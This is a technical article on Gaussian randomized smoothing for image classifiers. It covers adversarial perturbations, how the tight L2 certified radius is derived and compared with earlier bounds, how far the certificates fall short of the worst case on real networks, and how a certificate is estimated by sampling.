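# Gaussian randomized smoothing certificates and their limits in high dimension

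## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and smoothed classifiers

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose predictions come with a mathematical guarantee against small malicious changes to the input. It runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, on many copies of the same image, each with fresh random noise. The class that comes up most often becomes the prediction. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. A clear enough majority therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest distance that can be guaranteed from the vote alone when the noise is Gaussian, and used it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs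 in 1,000 classes. In 2020 several groups proved that the method is limited in high dimension if the adversary may change every pixel a little.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

These malicious changes are called adversarial perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a deep network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Theorists still study the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with pairs of pictures that look identical to a person, where a network correctly labels one picture "panda"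 and mislabels the other.

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has d = 150,528. If x is the original list and δ is the list of changes, the classifier receives x + δ. Two norms are commonly used to define a "small" δ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

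For an input x with three coordinates, the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) has L2 norm √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 and L-infinity norm 0.2. The inputs within L2 distance 0.3 of x form a solid sphere, the L2 ball of radius 0.3. Those within L-infinity distance 0.2 form a cube with sides of length 0.4, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.2. The perturbation (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) reaches a corner of the cube but falls outside the sphere, because its L2 norm is about 0.35. In d dimensions, each corner of an L-infinity ball of radius r lies at L2 distance r√d from the centre, which is about 1.7r in three dimensions, 55r for a CIFAR-10 image and 388r for the photograph.

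Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 can change one pixel value by 255 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, ten values by 80 each, or a thousand by 8 each. Neither norm describes every attack. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) point out that a sticker on a stop sign can change a few pixels by any amount, so a count of changed pixels describes it better, and that some attacks don't fit any norm.

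A classifier is robust at x with radius r if it returns the same class for x + δ as for x, for every δ in the ball of radius r. The difficulty is in the word "every". If an adversary may move each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 255 intensity levels, each value has up to 17 options and the ball holds up to 17 to the power 3,072 images. (Robust does not mean right, either. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input is perfectly robust, which is why the field counts the share of test images that a classifier gets right and holds steady.)

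### Defences with and without a proof

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it so far. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and adds the resulting adversarial images to the training data. But an attack can fail even when an adversarial image exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a seemingly robust network and an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that altered the prediction, but exhaustive search found one that changed it to "two". Defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's output probabilities, also looked robust until a stronger attack broke it. Tjeng,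 Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, list several more defences that were broken after publication.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, so the guarantee also holds against attacks invented later. Methods that produce such proofs are either exact or conservative. An exact method returns either a proof or an adversarial example for each input. For one classifier of handwritten digits and L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for the rest. A conservative method returns a proof or no answer, and it may return no answer even where the network is robust.

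Neither kind had reached full-size ImageNet networks by early 2019. Most networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, and each unit that a perturbation could switch on or off can double the number of cases an exact method must check. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take hours to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for a network of 300 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely by proving that most of the units could not switch, but Cohen and colleagues objected that networks of this size can be verified only after a kind of training that limits what they can express. Conservative methods avoid checking separate cases by carrying bounds forward layer by layer.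 The simplest keeps a lowest and a highest value for every unit and discards the information about which values can occur together, so on an ordinary network the bounds soon become too wide to prove anything. Tighter bounds take more computation. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced the computation needed to train with theirs from quadratic to linear in the number of hidden units and still could not reach ImageNet scale. Relaxing each layer separately also seems to limit how tight the bounds can get. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bound this approach can give, on small image sets, and the smallest perturbations that a standard attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the bound could rule out. Gowal and colleagues came closest to full-size ImageNet, using its pictures shrunk to 64 × 64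 pixels, and could verify about 6% of them against changes of a single intensity level.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call general-purpose verification an open problem. Deterministic certificates have since reached ImageNet by a different method, however. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks of one to two billion parameters from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

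### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing sidesteps the analysis of the network altogether. Let f be any classifier at all, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is a list of d independent random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most likely class on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it returns the runner-up. If f labels 80% of noisy copies "panda" and 15% "bear", then g returns "panda", with p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.15, regardless of how f labels the clean image.

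The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. Its typical L2 length is σ√d, about 194 for a 224 × 224 RGB image at σ = 0.5, whereas an adversarial perturbation might have length 1. But random noise has no preferred direction, and a network can learn to tolerate it.

A certified radius R is a distance within which a theorem guarantees that the prediction won't change, so g(x + δ) = g(x) whenever the L2 norm of δ is below R. R is a lower bound, and the prediction may well hold further out. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice people estimate it from many noisy copies of x, and the resulting certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

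Smoothing certificates use the function Φ and its inverse to turn probabilities into distances. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

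A one-dimensional example is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the input x is a single number, and f returns class A up to 0.5 and class B above it. After adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to x, f returns A with probability Φ((0.5 − x)/0.5).

| Input x (centre of the noise) | f(x) | Probability of A under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.841 |
| 0.1 | A | 0.788 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.655 |
| 0.49 | A | 0.508 |
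| 0.51 | B | 0.492 |
| 0.7 | B | 0.345 |

As x goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the output of f flips, while the probability changes by less than 0.02. In this example g makes exactly the same decisions as f, so the only gain from smoothing so far is that the probability at x = 0 already indicates how near the boundary is.

If f now wrongly returns B between 0.02 and 0.04, an adversary can fool it by moving the input only 0.03 from x = 0. But fewer than 2% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so the probability of A at x = 0 drops only from 0.841 to about 0.825. At x = 0.03, in the middle of the interval, the probability is still about 0.81. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A at both points.

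When the input shifts from x to x + δ, the probability of any set of noisy inputs changes by at most the total variation distance between the two noise distributions. For Gaussian noise this distance is 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of δ. A shift of 0.1 at σ = 0.5 gives 0.08, so a class with probability 0.825 keeps at least 0.745 after the shift, wherever the flaws of f lie. The bound guarantees that the class keeps its majority for shifts below about 0.42, and the sharper argument of Cohen and colleagues extends this radius to 0.47. The same holds in 150,528 dimensions, because Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate is rotationally symmetric. Only the L2 length of the shift matters, which is also why the guarantee is in the L2 norm. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) similarly describes averaging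 over noise as creating stability that the base function need not have.

### From heuristic to tight bound, 2017 to 2019

Averaging over noise began as a heuristic. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each adversarial version of a handwritten zero and found that the network still labelled most of them zero. They therefore classified each image by a vote among the network's labels for random points in such a cube, which they made as large as possible without reducing accuracy on clean images. A leading attack that had always succeeded against the plain network now succeeded less than 20% of the time on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. When they doubled the attack's perturbation, its success rate on the digits rose to as much as 64%, and no theorem limited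 how much further a better attack could raise it.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer and averaged the output over about ten runs. They offered no certificate either, but their CIFAR-10 network kept 86% accuracy under an attack that left an undefended one below 10%. They had to train the network with the noise, because adding it only at test time cut accuracy to around 20% even without an attack.

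The first robustness proof for smoothed classifiers came from differential privacy, a standard for database computations that requires enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Lecuyer and colleagues' method, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise makes the network's average scores differentially private with respect to the pixels, no small perturbation can move any score by more than a known amount, so the top class stays the same if its lead is large enough. The argument assumes almost nothing about the network, so they could apply it to Google's Inception network and obtain the first certified defence on ImageNet.

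Their radius was smaller than it needed to be. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) later proved a larger radius for the same Gaussian noise by replacing the privacy inequalities with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They also covered the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, by using Laplace noise.

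In February 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a certified radius that cannot be improved using only the class probabilities under noise. It is moderately larger than the radius of Li and colleagues and much larger than that of Lecuyer and colleagues. Because the proof no longer relied on differential privacy, Cohen and colleagues renamed the technique randomized smoothing.

They also proved that with Gaussian noise, and with nothing known about f beyond those probabilities, the perturbations one can rule out form exactly an L2 ball. They suspected that other noise distributions would lead to "similarly natural robustness guarantees" for other norms. A year later, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reviewed the progress in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Laplace noise worked for the L1 norm, and a discrete distribution worked for an adversary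 who may change a limited number of pixels. The L-infinity norm is the most common way to model an attack on images, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 8 or 16 intensity levels, but nobody had found a noise distribution that did for it what the Gaussian does for L2.

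## Deriving the tight L2 radius

Three groups derived a certified radius for Gaussian smoothing from the same three numbers: the noise level σ, the top-class probability p_A and the runner-up's probability p_B. Each group compared X = x + ε, a noisy copy of the clean input, with Y = x + δ + ε, a noisy copy of the input after the adversary has shifted it by δ. X and Y have Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centres, which are a distance r = ‖δ‖₂ apart. The base classifier f returns the top class, A, on X with probability p_A and the runner-up, B, with probability p_B. Each group bounded how far the probability of A can fall on Y and how far the probability of B can rise. They got different radii because they measured the overlap of the two distributions differently. This section uses an input with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 as a running example.

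### A radius from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues took over the definition of differential privacy almost unchanged. A randomized procedure M is differentially private with parameters β and η if

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + η

for every set S of outputs and every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′. (Privacy researchers usually write ε and δ for β and η.) For images, two inputs count as neighbours if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, here r. The parameter β limits the factor by which a probability can change, and η is a small extra allowance.

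A standard privacy theorem on the Gaussian mechanism shows that adding Gaussian noise to the input achieves this for any β up to 1 if σ = (r/β)·√(2 ln(1.25/η)). Any later computation on the noisy data, including f, keeps the guarantee, provided that f never receives the clean image. Lecuyer and colleagues also proved the inequality for average scores between 0 and 1, so f may return scores instead of a single label. They also allowed noise to be added after an early layer of the network, with σ multiplied by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a perturbation.

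Applying the inequality once to each class gives

p_A ≤ e^β · P(f(Y) = A) + η and P(f(Y) = B) ≤ e^β · p_B + η.

Class A therefore stays ahead of B on the shifted input whenever p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · η. This guarantee is deterministic, whatever the value of the allowance η.

Cohen and colleagues solved the condition for r and obtained

R = the largest value over β of σβ / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) · p_B))),

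where β may be at most 1 and at most ½ ln(p_A/p_B). In the running example the best choice is β = 1. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 4.65/0.916 ≈ 5.07, and R ≈ 0.55σ.

More confidence hardly increases the certified radius. Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, where f returns A practically everywhere and the true radius is infinite, the formula yields only 0.57σ. This is because β is capped, as the standard theorem covers only strong privacy, where β is small.

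### A radius from the Rényi divergence

Li and colleagues measured the overlap with the Rényi divergence instead. For an order λ greater than 1, the divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D_λ(Q‖P) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E[(Q/P)^λ],

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero if Q and P are identical. A larger λ puts more weight on outcomes that are much likelier under Q than under P.

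The Rényi divergence of order λ between two Gaussians with the same σ and centres a distance r apart is exactly λr²/(2σ²). By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between them. The base classifier f is such a function, since it maps the noisy images X and Y to labels. The label distributions for X and Y therefore diverge by at most λr²/(2σ²), whatever f is.

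It remains to work out how far a distribution of labels must move before another class wins. Roughly, the cheapest way is to take probability from A and give it to B until the two tie. Li and colleagues proved that any distribution with a different winner has a divergence of at least −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where

M = (½(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ)).

M is a generalized mean of p_A and p_B, with power 1 − λ. If the two probabilities are equal, M equals both of them, the logarithm is zero and there is no certificate. As they move apart, M falls below their ordinary average, and the logarithm grows in size. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r gives

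R = the largest value over λ > 1 of σ · √(−(2/λ) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)).

In the running example, the best order is λ ≈ 1.4, which gives M ≈ 0.039, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, and R ≈ 1.91σ.

Anyone recomputing this should use the formula from Li and colleagues, because the appendix in which Cohen and colleagues restate it misprints the outer exponent in M as 1 − λ. A generalized mean needs 1/(1 − λ). With the misprinted exponent, the running example would get a radius above 3σ at λ = 3, and the radius would keep growing with λ, so the formula would certify everything. The error seems confined to the printed formula, because Cohen and colleagues describe their own radius as moderately larger than Li's, which it would not be with the wrong exponent.

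### The worst classifier for a given shift

For a fixed perturbation δ, Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that return A on X with probability 0.99 and find the one that returns A least often on Y. If even that classifier returns A on Y more often than not, then so does f, and the argument requires no other information about f.

A small example with only four possible noisy images shows how to find the worst classifier.

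| Noisy image | Probability under X | Probability under Y | Ratio Y/X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Suppose that f returns A with probability 0.7 on X. If f labels images 1, 3 and 4 as A, the probability of A on Y is higher, at 0.8. If f labels images 1 and 2 as A, the probability on X is still 0.7, but the probability on Y is only 0.3. No classifier that returns A with probability 0.7 on X can have a lower probability of A on Y. The worst classifier labels images as A starting with the lowest ratio of probability under Y to probability under X, and stops when their total probability under X reaches 0.7.

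The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) is the same rule for continuous distributions. Suppose X and Y have probability densities μ_X and μ_Y, and let S be the set of points z where μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t, for some threshold t. If f returns A on X with at least the probability that X falls in S, then f returns A on Y with at least the probability that Y falls in S.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h(z) be the probability that f returns A at the point z, which is 0 or 1 unless f is itself random. Then

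P(f(Y) = A) − P(Y ∈ S) = ∫ h·μ_Y over the outside of S − ∫ (1 − h)·μ_Y over S.

The density μ_Y exceeds t·μ_X outside S and is at most t·μ_X inside S. Replacing μ_Y with t·μ_X therefore can't increase the right-hand side. The right-hand side then equals t·(P(f(X) = A) − P(X ∈ S)), which is at least zero by assumption.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best test between two hypotheses. A statistician receives one sample and has to decide whether it came from X, the null hypothesis, or from Y, the alternative. She caps how often she declares "Y" when the truth is X, and within that limit wants to detect Y as often as possible. The best test declares "Y" exactly where the ratio μ_Y/μ_X is above a threshold. The classifier f is also a test between X and Y if we read the label A as "X" and every other label as "Y". Its false alarm rate is 1 − p_A, or 1% in the running example. An adversary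 wants f to return a label other than A on the shifted image, which means he wants the test to detect the shift. The lemma limits how well any test can do this, including a neural network.

For Gaussian noise the ratio is simple:

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²)/(2σ²)) = exp((2δᵀ(z − x) − r²)/(2σ²)).

Here δᵀ(z − x) multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. It measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. All the other directions cancel, so the ratio depends only on this one number, even for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates. The ratio increases with this number, so the points with a ratio below a threshold are those that don't lie too far along δ. They form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ. The worst classifier for a given shift is therefore linear, unlike a modern network.

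Now it only remains to place the boundary. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ. The half-space that reaches a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in that direction contains X with probability exactly p_A. The centre of Y lies r closer to the boundary, so the half-space contains Y with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the lemma, every classifier with top-class probability p_A on X returns A on Y at least this often. A shift of length r therefore lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's probability by at most r/σ. In the running example, p_A = 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2.33. After a shift of σ, this value is still at least 1.33, so the probability of A is at least 0.908. After a shift of 2σ, the probability is at least 0.628, and it cannot fall to one half until the shift reaches 2.33σ. With two classes, this completes the proof, and the certified radius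 is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more classes, A can win with less than half of the votes, so the runner-up needs a bound of its own. The lemma also works in reverse: among all classifiers that return B on X with probability p_B, the one that returns B most often on Y assigns to B the half-space farthest along δ. Its probability on Y is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

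and solving for r gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The same argument covers every other class, since none of them has a higher probability on X than p_B. If f labels 80% of the noisy copies "panda" and 15% "bear", then R = (σ/2) · (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.94σ. If we know only that "panda" has 80%, p_B could be as high as 20%, and the radius drops to 0.84σ.

The theorem places no condition on f, which may even be random. The dimension d does not appear in the formula, though it can affect the radius through p_A. The radius is proportional to σ for fixed p_A and p_B, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0. That makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach any point, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere. The proof still works if one replaces p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound, which is necessary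 when they are estimated from samples.

### The three radii compared

The table gives the three radii as multiples of σ for several values of p_A, with p_B = 1 − p_A.

| p_A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

At σ = 0.5, the running example has tight certified radii of 0.28, 0.95 and 1.16. The Rényi bound gives about four fifths of the tight radius in each row. The privacy bound gives less than a third in the first row, and the gap widens as confidence grows.

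The definition of differential privacy is sharp enough to give the tight radius; the loss comes from the textbook formula that links β, η and σ. For each β, there is a smallest η that makes the privacy inequality true, called a hockey-stick divergence. Rose and Oprea recount that Dvijotham and colleagues showed in 2020 that certificates based on these divergences can recover the optimal radius. In the running example, with a shift of 2.33σ and β = 2.7, the smallest valid η is about 0.35. The probability of B can then rise to at most e^2.7 × 0.01 + 0.35, or about 0.5, which is just enough for a tie. The textbook theorem does not cover this case because it caps β at 1.

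The Rényi divergence bound is slightly loose for a different reason. For each order λ, the divergence reduces the relation between two distributions to one number, which many pairs of distributions share. Some of these pairs are easier to tell apart at the relevant threshold than two shifted Gaussians are, and the bound must hold for them too.

### A second proof, from slopes

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) derives the same radius more briefly, using how steeply the smoothed probability can change as the input moves. Let F be any function that assigns each image a score between 0 and 1, and let F̂(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. For the certificate, F is 1 where f returns a given class and 0 elsewhere, so F̂ is the probability of that class.

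They show that Φ⁻¹(F̂(x)) changes by at most r/σ when x moves by a distance r, which makes it Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The theorem follows because when the adversary shifts the input by r, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by at most r/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so it can't close before r reaches (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), with p_A and p_B taken at the original input.

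To prove the Lipschitz property, consider the slope of F̂ at x in some direction u, where u has length 1. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives

slope = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σZ) · uᵀZ],

where Z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Suppose F has average p at x. To make the slope as large as possible, F should be 1 where uᵀZ is large and 0 where it is small. Any other arrangement can be improved by moving some of the score from a point with a smaller uᵀZ to one with a larger uᵀZ, which leaves the average unchanged. So the steepest F is again a half-space, the set where uᵀZ ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p), and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The function Φ⁻¹ itself has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule the two slopes multiply, φ cancels, and 1/σ is left.

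This is the Neyman–Pearson argument applied to an infinitely small shift, and the worst case is the same half-space. But it is more general in one respect, since F can be any score between 0 and 1. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses this kind of generality to certify saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. Its theorem applies to any bounded method of computing the map. In a later footnote, Cohen and colleagues credit both papers with the general Lipschitz result.

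Converting the scores to standard deviations makes the result tight. Salman and colleagues also proved a simpler bound, that F̂ has a slope of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. This gives a radius of 0.63σ times the score gap, p_A − p_B, so the radius can never exceed 0.63σ. Since φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is never more than 0.40, one can halve the slope bound and so double the radius. The running example then gets 1.23σ, still only about half of 2.33σ, because a straight-line bound uses the steepest possible slope all the way, whereas a probability near 0.99 can fall only slowly at first.

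### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight because nobody can prove a larger one from p_A and p_B alone. Their second theorem makes this precise. Take any perturbation δ longer than R, and assume that p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Then there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities on X whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. (The assumption costs nothing. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, one can lower the bound on p_B to 1 − p_A and get a larger radius.)

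The classifier that shows the radius is tight already appears in the first proof. It returns A on the half-space that extends σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input along δ, B beyond σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B), and other classes in between. If p_A is 80% for "panda" and p_B is 15% for "bear", the "panda" region ends at 0.84σ and the "bear" region begins at 1.04σ. The certified radius is the midpoint, 0.94σ. A Gaussian centred there gives the two classes equal probabilities of about 0.46, and moving the centre any farther along δ makes "bear" more likely than "panda".

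Because this works in every direction, certifying any point outside the L2 ball, such as the corners of a surrounding cube, would require more information about f.

The bad classifier, though, is built to suit a δ the adversary has already chosen. A real f is fixed before δ is chosen and may be far from the worst case. How far depends on f, and two simple classifiers show the extremes.

The radius is exact when f is a linear classifier with two classes, which returns the sign of wᵀx + b for some weight vector w and number b. The distance from x to its boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. Smoothing changes none of its predictions, because a Gaussian centred on one side of the boundary has more than half of its mass on that side. The top-class probability p_A is Φ(distance/σ), so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals the distance for every σ. A slightly longer perturbation pointing straight at the boundary changes the prediction.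 In the earlier one-dimensional example with its boundary at 0.5, the probability of A at x = 0 and σ = 0.5 was 0.841, which is Φ(1), so the certified radius is 0.5. Even for a linear classifier, the ball is exact only in the direction of the boundary, because a perturbation parallel to the boundary can have any length without changing the prediction.

At the other extreme, the certified radius can be nearly zero when the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that returns −1 on an interval around zero and +1 everywhere else, and smooth it with σ = 1. If the interval runs from −0.668 to 0.668, noise around x = 0 lands outside it with probability 0.504, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 at zero with a certified radius of only 0.01. The interval captures the most noise at x = 0, so the probability of +1 is lowest there and rises with distance,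 reaching 0.68 at x = 1. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 everywhere, and its true radius at zero is infinite. Adjusting the interval's width can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

The certificate fails here because a probability of 0.504 is consistent with both the interval classifier and a very different one, a half-space whose boundary lies 0.01 from x. The certified radius must hold for both. A certificate that uses more than p_A and p_B, such as how the probability changes near x, can in principle distinguish them.

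### How far a real network is from the worst case

The slack in a deep network's certificates has to be measured, because the network's decision regions are neither half-spaces nor intervals. To estimate it, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial perturbation longer than R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

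The attack is a form of projected gradient descent. At each step, it moves the image a short distance in the direction that most increases the network's loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low score. If the image leaves the permitted ball, the attack moves it back inside. Because the target was a smoothed classifier, Cohen and colleagues averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 20 steps.

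Cohen and colleagues maximized the average loss over noisy copies of the input, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class. They warned that this was not quite the right quantity to maximize, and left effective attacks on smoothed classifiers to others. Salman and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants to change the vote should average the scores first and then take the logarithm.

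A hypothetical two-class example shows why it matters whether an attack averages the loss or the score over noisy copies. Suppose one perturbation lowers the correct class's score to 0.4 on every copy, so the correct class loses every vote. Another leaves the score at 0.9 on 80% of the copies and lowers it to 0.0001 on the rest, so the correct class keeps 80% of the votes. The average loss is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 1.93 for the second, because the logarithm makes the loss very large when the score is tiny. An attack that maximizes the average loss would therefore choose the second perturbation and fail. The average scores are 0.40 and 0.72, so minimizing the average score would lead the attack to the first perturbation, which succeeds.

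Salman and colleagues used the corrected objective to attack the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues. Using more noisy copies per step, up to about 128, made the attack stronger and brought the measured accuracy closer to the certified accuracy. With one copy per step, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier.

The figures of 17% and 53% are therefore minimums, and a better attack on the same ImageNet model might well have found more adversarial examples. Part of the remaining gap comes from the experiment rather than the theorem, because R was computed from a cautious estimate of p_A and was slightly smaller than its exact value. For at least 53% of the attacked images, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The search found no adversarial example for the other 47%, so the true distance for those images is unknown.

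## Computing a certificate for one image by sampling

The radius formula depends on the top-class probability p_A. Computing p_A exactly means integrating the Gaussian density over all the inputs that f labels A. Nobody has a usable description of this region for a neural network, and the only practical way to check whether a point is in it is to run the network on that point. Even a grid with two values per coordinate would take 2^3072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image.

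Random sampling works because its accuracy does not depend on the dimension. The classifier assigns each noisy copy to A with probability p_A, so the number assigned to A among n independent copies follows a binomial distribution. The share assigned to A has a standard deviation of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), whether the image has 3,072 coordinates or 150,528. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, PREDICT for finding the class g(x) and CERTIFY for finding a class together with a certified radius. Both keep the chance of a wrong result below a chosen failure probability α.

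### PREDICT

PREDICT takes the image x, the noise level σ, the number of samples n and the failure probability α.

1. Run f on n noisy copies of x and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least this uneven in either direction.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

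The third step is a two-sided binomial test. Picking the two leading classes after seeing the votes would normally bias such a test, but Hung and Fithian showed in 2019 that the test remains valid for checking whether the leader in a sample is the true leader. PREDICT therefore returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α, and an abstention does not count as an error.

With α = 0.001 and votes split between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it gets at least 67 of 100 votes, about 553 of 1,000, or about 5,165 of 10,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

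PREDICT can return a class that has less than a majority of the votes. If A gets 30 votes out of 100, B gets 5, and the other 65 are scattered over many classes, the test compares only the 30 with the 5. In 35 flips, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about twice in 100,000 attempts, so PREDICT returns A.

### CERTIFY

A certificate needs a numerical bound on p_A, and this takes many more samples.

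1. Run f on n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for the guessed class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For any candidate value p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of k or more votes out of n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, and any smaller p makes the probability less than α. The bound exceeds the true p_A only if the count lands in an upper tail with total probability at most α. It equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so software can compute it with a single function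 call.

The usual shortcut of subtracting about three standard errors from the observed share is dangerous here. If all the votes agree, the estimated standard error is zero, so the shortcut gives p_A = 1 and an infinite radius. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution and is valid for every n and p_A.

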